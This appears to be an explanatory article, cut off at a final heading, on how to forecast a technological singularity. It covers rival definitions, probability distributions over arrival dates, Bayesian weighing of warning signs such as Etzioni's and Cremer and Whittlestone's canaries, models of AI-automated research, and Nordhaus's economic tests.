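# Early-warning signs of a technological singularity, and planning under a wide spread of forecast dates

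## What is being forecast, and how a forecast date is expressed

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which machine intelligence drives progress so fast that past trends no longer help predict what comes next. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point where a quantity becomes infinite or a theory breaks down. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technical change so rapid that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Later writers used the word for several different events, so a warning sign or forecast date for one may be of little use in forecasting another.

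### Three meanings of "singularity"

The oldest worked-out version is the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the idea in more measurable terms, as AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances fit into months or less. In this account, AI systems first enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it further. The paper concentrates on software because a developer can use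 an improved program for research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, adopted Good's feedback loop in *Technological Singularity* (1993) but drew a different conclusion from it. He argued that people cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do, so the arrival of such minds is a point where "our old models must be discarded". He thought writers of careful science fiction had already met this difficulty, because their extrapolations kept running into an "opaque wall across the future". He expected the event between 2005 and 2030, and allowed for several routes to it, including AI, computer networks and enhanced human brains. His singularity required superhuman intelligence, since rapid progress without it would produce only a glut of technical riches. A singularity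 defined as a limit on prediction is hard to date because no statistic crosses a threshold when it arrives.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus defines the singularity in a way that statistics can measure, as a boundary in the growth of computing and AI after which economic growth accelerates sharply. Cheap computation alone does not produce this, because people also need physical goods and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how easily information can replace these. If buyers or producers can substitute it easily, the fast-improving part of the economy takes a growing share and raises total growth. Otherwise, the slow-improving part dominates and further gains in computing eventually stop mattering. In Nordhaus's simulation, the acceleration becomes clear when output grows by about 20% a year,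 which doubles an economy in under four years. He also devised tests for whether the singularity was approaching, and in 2015 they indicated that it was not near.

The word has other meanings besides these three. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine in all, including an inflexion point at which growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean. His three largest groupings are accelerating change, a horizon of prediction, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. These need not occur together, though writers often assume they do. Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Sandberg also describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines that replace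 human workers raise the growth rate at least tenfold, even though the model does not assume that technical progress speeds up with the economy.

Nor does any of the three require a quantity to become infinite. Sandberg regards the belief that it must, and that singularities are therefore unphysical, as an unfortunate effect of the name. The mathematics behind the confusion is short. Let *X* be the stock of knowledge and suppose that it grows according to

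d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^φ

where *g* is a constant and φ describes how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ = 1, growth is exponential. With *X* starting at 1 and *g* at 0.05 a year, knowledge is about 2.7 times as large after 20 years. If φ = 2, the same starting values give a doubling after 10 years and a twentyfold increase after 19, and in year 20 the equation has no finite answer. Sandberg's advice is to read such a result as the place where the model ceases to apply, because something it leaves out becomes important. The model can still describe the years before that point well.

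### The events that forecasters date instead

A singularity has no agreed test, so forecasters usually predict dates for AI milestones that they expect to precede it or bring it about. One of the narrower milestones is the automated coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as AI good enough that a leading AI developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An automated researcher would take over all AI research and development, including choosing what to try next. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi distinguishes an automated researcher from AI that can do every digital task, and complains that people who exchange forecast dates are often talking about different things.

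Surveys of AI researchers have asked about human-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser term. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In January 2026 the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, edited by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, reported a dispute over whether an existing model, Claude Opus 4.5, already met that definition. Cotra thought it did not, and gave running a profitable vending machine as an example of something it could not yet do. If informed people can disagree about whether the same system has reached a milestone, that milestone will not have a precise date even in hindsight.

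Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world rather than by what a system can do. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord looks for civilisation-scale changes, such as AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Superintelligence is again defined by ability, and has the highest threshold. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) applies the term to AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

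In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put his median date for an automated coder at mid-2028. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. One person could hold both dates without contradiction, because they refer to different events. Kokotajlo's test concerns a single occupation inside a single company, while Ord's concerns the pace of science and technology everywhere, which also depends on laboratories, factories and how fast people adopt what machines invent. Some of the ten-year gap may reflect a real difference of opinion, but the two dates alone aren't enough to tell how much.

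If event B cannot happen before event A, then the probability that B has happened by any given year is never higher than the probability for A, and B's median date cannot be earlier than A's. The gap between the two dates has to be forecast separately. Sandberg summarises a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff in which machines reach roughly human ability in science or industry, and growth then runs away after a delay that depends on spending. At three levels of spending, each a tenth of the one before, the delay is about 5, 11 and 21 years. On that model, a perfect forecast of human-level AI would still leave the date of the singularity uncertain by well over a decade.

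### How a forecast expresses a date

A careful forecaster divides 100% of the probability among the years in which the event might happen and the possibility that it never does, rather than naming a single year. The table shows an invented forecast for an AI milestone, made at the start of 2027.

| Period | Probability that the event falls in the period | Density (per year) | Cumulative probability by the end of the period | Hazard rate for the period |
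|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 15% | 3% | 15% | 15% |
| 2032–2036 | 30% | 6% | 45% | 35% |
| 2037–2041 | 20% | 4% | 65% | 36% |
| 2042–2046 | 10% | 2% | 75% | 29% |
| 2047–2051 | 10% | 2% | 85% | 40% |
| 2052–2056 | 5% | 1% | 90% | 33% |
| Never | 10% | – | – | – |

Density is probability per unit of time, and it is the height of the curve in most published charts of AI forecasts. Cumulative probability is the chance that the event has happened by a certain date. In this example it stops at 90%, because the remaining 10% is the probability that the event never happens.

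The mode is the date at which probability density is highest, here somewhere in 2032–2036. The forecaster gives only a 45% chance that the event will have happened by the end of that period, though people tend to hear the mode as the date when she expects it. The median is the date at which cumulative probability reaches 50%, which is early 2038 if she spreads the probability evenly within each period. The forecast has no average date because "never" has no year to average. Some forecasters instead give the median on condition that the event happens. Here, that excludes the 10% chance of "never" and makes the median earlier, at the end of 2036, although the forecaster's opinion hasn't changed.

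Confusing a forecast's mode with its median has already caused trouble. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note to say that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Ord gives figures for a related forecast by Kokotajlo of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode is 2028 and the median is 2030, with only a 27% chance of arrival by 2028.

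An 80% interval runs from the date by which arrival has a 10% chance to the date by which it has a 90% chance. In the invented example, it runs from spring 2030 to the end of 2056. The forecaster gives a one-in-five chance that the true outcome lies outside it. If she had put 11% on "never" instead of 10%, the cumulative probability would not have reached 90% at any date, and the interval would have had no upper end.

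The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given period if it has not happened before. Seen from 2027, the event has a 10% chance of falling in 2047–2051. But someone who reaches 2047 without having seen it can rule out the earlier years, which held 75% of the original probability. The next five years hold 10 of the remaining 25 points, so the hazard rate is 10 divided by 25, or 40%. This is the highest figure in its column, although the density for those years is a third of its peak. The danger, or the opportunity, can therefore grow for people who are still waiting even as the density curve falls.

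### Indicators, and the problem of acting on them

A singularity forecast should change as evidence comes in. Much of that evidence comes from indicators, which are quantities or events that people watch because they should look different if the singularity is approaching. A leading indicator changes before the event, while a lagging indicator changes only once the event is under way. For a storm, a falling barometer is a leading indicator. It gives people time to prepare, but it sometimes falls when no storm follows. Overflowing gutters are a lagging indicator, hard to mistake but too late to be of much use.

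Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the event being forecast. If a top AI company dismissed all its software engineers and kept operating as before, that would be a lagging sign of an automated coder and might be a leading sign of an economic acceleration. Economic growth of 20% a year would confirm Nordhaus's singularity only after it had begun.

The leading signs are the ones in dispute. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones magazine, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of the models themselves. Anthropic withheld the most important data as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it. Naam's *The Most Important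 Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the same month, uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems manage far shorter tasks in real research work than the well-known projections imply. It uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail. The alarmed and the sceptical are therefore relying largely on evidence from different companies.

The dates vary as widely as the readings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ord contrasts this with the forecast of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Ord's own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100. He doubts that the uncertainty will be resolved before the events arrive,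 when only the crudest responses will still be possible. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that an intelligence explosion would move too fast for ordinary policymaking, so governments have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears. A legislature that wants AI companies to report on an intelligence explosion from its first months has to pass the reporting law while experts still disagree about whether one will ever start.

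## What makes a warning sign informative

A warning sign is worth watching if it appears early enough to act on and is rarely a false alarm. It should also be something that people with different expectations of the future would not all have predicted. Many of the signs proposed since the 1990s fail at least one of these tests.

### Lead time, false alarms and rival predictions

Lead time is the interval between the sign and the event. How much is enough depends on what people plan to do with it. Six months might let an AI company tighten its security, but few legislatures could draft and pass a law in that time. Lead time also depends on how suddenly the event unfolds. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* contrasted a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years, with a hard takeoff, which might be over in less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. He compared the warning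 before a hard takeoff to the warning before an avalanche or an earthquake. He still took the idea seriously three years later, in a passage that appears in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, where he imagines a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". If a singularity happens that way, hardly any indicator will give useful notice, so people who watch indicators are counting on a slower transition.

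A false alarm is a sign that is not followed by the event, and a miss is an event that arrives without the sign. Anyone who sets a threshold has to accept more of one to get fewer of the other. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, prefer false alarms, arguing that spending slightly too much on monitoring is better than missing the chance to anticipate a large technological change. This is persuasive when the response is cheap, as monitoring is, but much less so when the response is to halt an industry. People who have sat through several false alarms may also ignore the next one.

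The remaining test is whether people with rival views predict different readings of the sign. Someone who expects a singularity by 2035 and someone who expects none this century may both predict that next year's chips will be faster than this year's, so faster chips would give neither a reason to change her mind.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In its simplest form,

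odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a singularity will begin within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 9. She is watching for a sign that she thinks has an 80% chance of appearing soon if she is in such a world and a 40% chance if she is not. The likelihood ratio is 2. If the sign appears, her odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%. For a sign that has the same 80% chance in the first case but only an 8% chance in the second, the ratio is 10, the odds become 10 to 9, and the probability rises to about 53%.

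| | Weak sign | Strong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the sign if a singularity is coming | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of the sign if it is not | 40% | 8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 10 |
| Probability of a singularity if the sign appears | 18% | 53% |
| Probability of a singularity if it does not | 3.6% | 2.4% |

The two signs are equally likely to appear when a singularity is coming, but the weak sign appears more often when one isn't. In 1,000 imaginary histories that fit the forecaster's beliefs, a singularity is coming in 100, and each sign appears in 80 of those. In the other 900, the weak sign appears in 360 and the strong sign in 72. People who propose a sign usually explain why a singularity would produce it, which supports only the top row of the table, and less often ask what else would produce it.

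Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Three independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 8, which would raise a forecaster's probability from 10% to 47%. If a single advance in language models set off all three, the second and third would add almost no evidence beyond the first.

The rule also doesn't determine which numbers to put into it. Two people can start from the same 10% estimate, see the same sign and still disagree, because one thinks the sign had a 40% chance of appearing anyway and the other thinks it was nearly certain to.

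### Vinge's symptoms

In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed symptoms of an approaching singularity. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work, leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller elite, and the long-predicted technological unemployment would finally arrive. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would quickly become commonplace. People in other creative fields would come to share science-fiction writers' difficulty in imagining the future. Vinge had already heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce everything visible.

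These symptoms are rather weak evidence. Ordinary automation also takes over increasingly skilled work, and the internet spread ideas faster without superhuman intelligence. Mass unemployment would be harder to attribute to other causes, but it would probably come late, since employers must first adopt the machines. Vinge himself thought the event that set off the runaway would probably surprise even the researchers responsible.

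More unusually, Vernor Vinge also asked what people would see if no singularity were coming. He considered the possibility that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of 1993 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. In the 2005 talk he added two more symptoms: large software projects would collapse, and demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's law, the exponential growth in the number of components on a chip. He based these on a half-joking law of his own, that the maximum effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Under that law, each doubling of hardware power adds the same amount to what software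 can do, so exponential progress in chips yields only linear progress in programs.

Sufficient hardware may be necessary for a singularity, but we can infer little from its arrival about how many years remain. Vinge (2010), in notes for a talk to an AI conference, observed that computers had passed a thousand trillion operations a second, in line with the projections of the roboticist Hans Moravec. He kept to his forecast of a singularity between 2005 and 2030, and said that the run-up to a singularity ought to be easier to study than its aftermath. Moravec had projected in 1988 that hardware for roughly human-level performance would be available by 2010, but human-level AI did not come with it. Vinge had allowed for that in 1993, when he said that the software would probably need many false starts.

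Vinge's essay "Signs of the Singularity" appeared in a special report of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, alongside articles by Zorpette and Horgan (2008) in *The Singularity*. It describes five routes to superhuman intelligence:

- AI in computers
- closer links between people and computers
- biomedical improvement of the brain
- humanity and its networks becoming effective enough to count as a superhuman being
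- a similar awakening among the tiny processors built into everyday objects, which Vinge called Digital Gaia

The routes differ in how easy it would be to confirm that a singularity had happened. Vinge thought the network route would be the most open to dispute, because there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman entity. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny, because the everyday world would become so strange.

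To track progress, Vinge borrowed an image from the economist Robin Hanson, in which the tasks that only people can do are land and the abilities of machines are rising water. The land was once a continent. By the end of the 1900s it had shrunk to an archipelago, and the question was whether any island was safe. The image gives a direction but no date, and it doesn't show which tasks matter most. An AI system that took over chip design or AI research could speed up the automation of other tasks, whereas one that took over bookkeeping probably would not.

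The same choice arises with a list by the roboticist Rodney Brooks in the same report. Brooks held that a true artificial general intelligence would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old, and that these might take 10 years or 100. If all four are necessary, a robot's lack of manual dexterity proves that the machine he had in mind has not arrived. It is much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion in software, which might not require dexterity to begin.

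### Etzioni's canaries

In *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* (*MIT Technology Review*, February 2020), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, proposed several achievements that could warn of human-level AI, as canaries once warned coal miners of bad air. They were programs that formulate their own learning problems, self-driving cars, AI doctors, and success in limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. AI had not yet achieved any of these, and he thought that when it achieved one, people would still have ample time to prepare for human-level AI.

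Machines have come furthest on limited Turing tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, the judges picked it over the actual person as the human 73% of the time.

Self-driving cars have arrived in a restricted form. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it was carrying paying passengers in several other American cities. Its cars drive only in areas the company has mapped and approved. Whether this warning sign has appeared depends on whether "self-driving" means driving without a human in some places or driving anywhere a human can.

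The evidence on AI doctors is similarly mixed. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) compared Google's system AMIE with primary-care doctors in text consultations with actors who played patients. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. But typed conversations with actors differ greatly from general practice, and doing well in them does not show that a system can examine a patient or take responsibility for her care.

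The remaining canary, AI that formulates its own learning problems, bears most directly on an intelligence explosion. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial case from a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. An employee of a leading AI company said he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments for future models, far more than he could have built himself. AI was building the environments, but a person had decided that they were needed. OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher", which would presumably make such decisions itself, by March 2028.

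One of the four canaries has collapsed, self-driving cars count as a second on a generous reading, and the other two are unsteady. Someone who accepted the list in 2020 should now think human-level AI is closer than she did then. It is hard to say how much closer, because the list doesn't specify how good an AI doctor or driver has to be, or give the probability that each canary would collapse even if human-level AI were not close. Success on the conversation test may be a real warning, but it could equally show that imitating a person for five minutes takes less general intelligence than people had supposed. Etzioni's promise of ample time is also untested, since nobody yet knows how long the interval will be.

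### Finding canaries by mapping what depends on what

Etzioni chose his canaries himself. His article prompted Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, to look for a systematic way to choose them. They argue that abilities tend to build on one another, so progress on a few underlying abilities should come before progress on many others. Their method starts with a chosen event and has three steps.

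In step one, researchers ask experts for milestones on the way to the event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, rather than asking them directly what human-level AI requires, since nobody is trained to answer that. They also suggest asking psychologists which human abilities machines still lack. Overcoming each limitation then becomes a milestone. The experts should come from many fields, including the study of animal minds, because part of the question is the order in which mental abilities develop.

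In step two, the experts draw a map of the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely, though A need not be sufficient for B. The experts can give arrows different weights if they know enough.

The third step is to look for milestones with unusually many arrows leading out, and for bottlenecks, which block the only path to something important. An advance on one of these milestones, called canaries, suggests that several other advances may soon follow.

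Cremer and Whittlestone tried this for high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that performs like an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. *Canaries in Technology Mines*, the earlier version of their work, describes interviews with 25 people. Nine came from machine learning, five from other parts of computer science with an AI speciality, and the rest from fields such as philosophy, psychology, mathematics and neuroscience. They were asked, among other things, what deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would never be able to do. Their answers gave 34 milestones, some of which may be the same problem under different names.

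The 2021 paper picked out three canaries:

- **Symbol-like representations.** The system breaks what it perceives into separate, abstract parts and can attach symbols to them. The map had this leading to grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- **Flexible memory.** The system stores knowledge in a form that it can retrieve, reuse and update.
- **Positing unobservables.** The system works with things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or another person's intentions.

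Flexible memory, for example, depends on compact representations, because storing raw experience would be unmanageable. In turn, five other capabilities depend on flexible memory. A system that can find and alter old memories can reinterpret them in light of new information, learn from changing data, keep learning over time, cope with settings where rewards come long after the actions that earned them, and draw analogies between new situations and old ones.

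Canaries have considerable limits, most of which Cremer and Whittlestone list. They drew the map themselves instead of convening the experts, so it is more a test of the method than a forecast of AI. Discovering a new arrow can turn an ordinary milestone into a canary. Deciding how many arrows are enough also takes judgement. For example, the earlier paper used the same interviews but named only the first two canaries. Experts may overrate the importance of their own fields, and the map is less reliable for more abstract events. Publishing a good map could also show AI developers what to work on and hasten the event. The method also assumes a useful delay between a canary and what follows it, though Cremer and Whittlestone accept that some canaries could lead to very rapid progress.

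They also say that only a record of predictions will show whether the method works, and five years have now produced a small part of that record. Language models write grammatical prose and solve difficult mathematical problems, two of the abilities downstream of symbol-like representations. But researchers did not agree that models had acquired such representations before these abilities appeared. A canary gives little warning if researchers cannot tell when it has occurred, even if the map is right. Flexible memory has been a better canary so far. Toner and colleagues reported in January 2026 that AI systems still could not accumulate knowledge and skills over time as people do, and treated this as a probable obstacle to automating AI research. If developers solved it, observers could check whether the abilities downstream of it on the map followed.

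### Whether any sign would make people act

An indicator can be good evidence and still not prompt anyone to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based an argument on this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported it. When two other people in the room, secretly working for the experimenters, ignored the smoke, only 10% did. Yudkowsky concludes that smoke under a door may be better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but that an alarm also creates common knowledge: everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

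His next premise is that a new technology can look remote even to the people about to build it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi doubted in 1939 that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Most people are further from the work than Wright or Fermi were, and know less about what the leading groups can do. They also judge a problem's difficulty by how hard it is with present tools. Those tools will keep failing until somebody finds better ones, so AGI may feel distant until shortly before it arrives.

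Yudkowsky infers from these premises that no event before AGI will make alarm socially acceptable the way a fire alarm does, and that people who wait for one before preparing will therefore wait too long. He challenges anyone who calls preparation premature to name the observation that would change their mind.

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She questions whether fear of embarrassment explains as much inaction as he supposes, and whether real fire alarms work mainly by removing that fear. People often respond to dangers for which no single alarm exists. A report, a public statement by respected experts or the sight of a few others taking precautions can each make concern a little more acceptable. She argues that the idea of a single decisive alarm distracts from these smaller ways of getting a group to act.

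Grace's reply weakens the claim that people need a fire alarm, but it does not show that the partial signals will come early enough. A separate problem is that Yudkowsky chose historical cases in which inventors were too pessimistic, while AI has plenty of cases in which people were too optimistic. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and Vinge noted in 1993 that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Together, the cases show that a builder's belief that a technology is near or far is poor evidence of when it will arrive. Yudkowsky's challenge to name an observation that would change one's mind still stands, and it applies equally to people who think AGI is near.

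### How both sides can explain away the same evidence

At a day-and-a-half CSET workshop, participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society discussed how far AI could automate AI research, and what observations would tell one future from another. Toner and colleagues report that those with strong views fell mainly into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced systems, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Each group could use its assumptions to explain why contrary evidence would turn out to be temporary.

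If people who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress each think an observation was about as likely on the other side's view as on their own, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 for both sides, and neither has to change its forecast. For example, AI systems have had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame poor software tools and predict a rapid catch-up once developers improve them. Similarly, when AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, someone who expects fast progress can argue that each automated task speeds up the automation of the next. Someone who expects slow progress can answer that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and grade, so automating them quickly only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

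The workshop report sets out four models of what might happen. In the explosion model, AI does a growing share of AI research. The boost it gives, perhaps 20% over unaided human work at first, grows to 10 times, then 100, then 1,000, and the faster progress overcomes each bottleneck in turn. The fizzle model begins the same way, but a given amount of computing power and other inputs yields too little new science to keep the improvements compounding, and AI's abilities level off.

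The third model takes its name from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as before, and the rest goes at the old speed, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI automates a share *p* of the work, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*), even if the automated part takes no time. Automating a sixth of the work gives at most the 20% boost that starts the explosion model, and automating 80% gives at most a fivefold speed-up. The later stages of the explosion model require the part still done at human speed to shrink to a tenth of the original work, then a hundredth, then a thousandth. In the Amdahl's-law model, it does not shrink that far because AI cannot take over some activities, such as devising whole research programmes or running data centres.

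In the expanding-pie model, people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of contributions that AI cannot yet make. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

| Model | Today's research tasks done by AI | Pace of AI progress | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Nearly all, eventually | Keeps accelerating | Shrinks towards nothing |
| Fizzle | A large and growing share | Stops accelerating, then levels off | Shrinks |
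| Amdahl's law | Stops well short of all | Rises to a ceiling | The same hard tasks as before |
| Expanding pie | A large and growing share | Possibly very fast | New kinds of task keep appearing |

The share of tasks that AI performs is the easiest of these readings to turn into a headline, but for a long time it distinguishes the models least, because all four predict that it will rise from a low level. A high share with a constant pace of progress would count against an explosion and in favour of a fizzle. Observers would have to compare that pace with the computing power developers use, since an increase in computing power could mask falling returns. If the share stuck at 80% and people still did the same remaining activities, that would point to Amdahl's law. If AI took over those activities too and researchers were busy with jobs that had not existed two years earlier, the expanding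 pie would fit better.

What researchers work on may therefore be a more informative sign than how much of the work AI does, and Toner and colleagues include it in a longer list of indicators. Its weakness is that even in the explosion model, new human tasks could appear for several years and then stop. Similarly, the workshop report notes that if nobody has hit a bottleneck, it may not exist or may not have begun to matter. Evidence about the hardest tasks, such as setting the direction of research, may not appear until shortly before full automation, so the signs that would best distinguish the models could give the least warning.

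Participants still wanted much better data, and agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible enough to justify preparing now. More data will help only if the slow and fast camps commit to predictions before it arrives. For example, a forecaster from each camp could write down how likely they think it is that AI will be choosing its own experiments by a given date. If the slow forecaster writes 10% and the fast one writes 60%, the result will give an observer who trusts both models equally a reason to favour one of them, but if both write 50%, it won't, and they needn't collect the data.

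## Signs in economic statistics and financial markets

Governments publish long-running figures on output, productivity, investment and interest rates, so economists can look for signs of a singularity without first agreeing on how to measure intelligence. But most of these figures cover a whole country, and a singularity might begin in a very small part of one.

### Why easy substitution could make growth explode

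Nordhaus's economic singularity depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch from one thing to another when relative prices change. Suppose information capital, such as computers and software, becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If firms respond by using 1.25% more of it per worker, the elasticity is 1.25.

As computing keeps getting cheaper, its share of spending grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If the relative price of information capital halves and the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 2.4 times as much of it per worker, and their spending on it rises by about 19% relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use about 1.7 times as much, and their relative spending falls by about 13%.

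The growth model behind this has two inputs, labour and information capital. Ignoring wear and tear,

growth of output = α × (growth in quality of capital + growth in quantity of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

where α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. In a perfectly competitive economy, α equals the share of national income that goes to owners of capital. With an elasticity below 1, α shrinks towards zero and output ends up growing no faster than the workforce. With an elasticity of exactly 1, α stays constant and growth is steady. With an elasticity above 1, α approaches 1, labour stops holding production back, and the formula becomes

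growth of output = *h* + *s* × (output / capital)

where *h* is the yearly improvement in the quality of capital and *s* is the share of output that people invest. Because each unit of capital keeps getting better, output per unit of capital also grows at the rate *h*, so growth itself accelerates. For example, let *h* be 10%, *s* be 20%, and output be half the capital stock. The economy then grows by 20% a year. Seven years later output per unit of capital has doubled and growth is 30%. After 14 years growth is 50%, and after 21 years it is 90%.

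Those figures describe an economy that capital already dominates. Nordhaus also simulated the approach to that point, with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages were rising by 200% a year in year 80, even though labour's share of income was heading for zero. Falling wages are therefore not a sign of an approaching singularity in this model. But if he divides workers into types, wages fall for those whom machines can replace perfectly, along with the price of the machines.

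### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for these patterns in American data, using a number of tests that varies between versions of his paper. Futurism, a technology news site, described an early version with seven indicators, two of which were met. The January 2017 revision has one test of consumer demand and six of production. The article published in 2021 has six indicators.

The demand test is whether consumers shift their spending towards goods that are rapidly getting cheaper. Nordhaus used records of 89 categories of consumption going back to 1929 and found a slight shift away from such goods, which has slowed the growth of total consumption by around 0.1% a year. Even a shift towards them would not have implied a singularity, because demand can pull overall growth up only to the rate of the fastest sector, and growth accelerates without limit only through substitution in production.

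The six production tests gave these results:

- **An elasticity of substitution above 1: ambiguous.** Estimates for capital and labour are close to 1, and the data cannot settle which side of it the true value lies on. The elasticity between information capital and other inputs appears to be above 1, but for computing equipment it may have fallen below 1 since 2000.
- **Rising productivity growth: negative.** Total factor productivity is the part of output that changes in the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Its growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014.
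- **A rising share of income for capital: positive.** The share has risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. In the simulation, economic growth passes 20% a year when capital's share passes 80%. At the recent pace, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years.
- **An accelerating rise in capital relative to output: negative.** The overall ratio has fallen slowly since 1960. Information capital has risen relative to output, but only modestly.
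- **A rising share of information capital in all capital: positive.** On its 1960–2012 trend, this share would take more than a century to reach 80%.
- **Hidden productivity growth: negative.** Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. If so, industries that buy its technology should show unexplained gains, and there was no broad sign of these up to 2014.

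Nordhaus's conclusion that the singularity was not near fits the American economy up to about 2015, but his projected dates are much weaker evidence. He got them by extending past trends in a straight line, which he called a primitive exercise, and a singularity is by definition a break in past trends. Some economists also attribute much of the rise in capital's share to housing or measurement error. If they are right, even that positive result has little to do with computers.

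A deeper problem with the first test is that past estimates of the elasticity describe machines that still needed people to run them. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none removes labour from the calculation altogether. If AI makes the second kind of change common, the elasticity could rise well above anything in the historical record. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* finds that economic considerations give no good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century.

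### Stanford's monthly tracker

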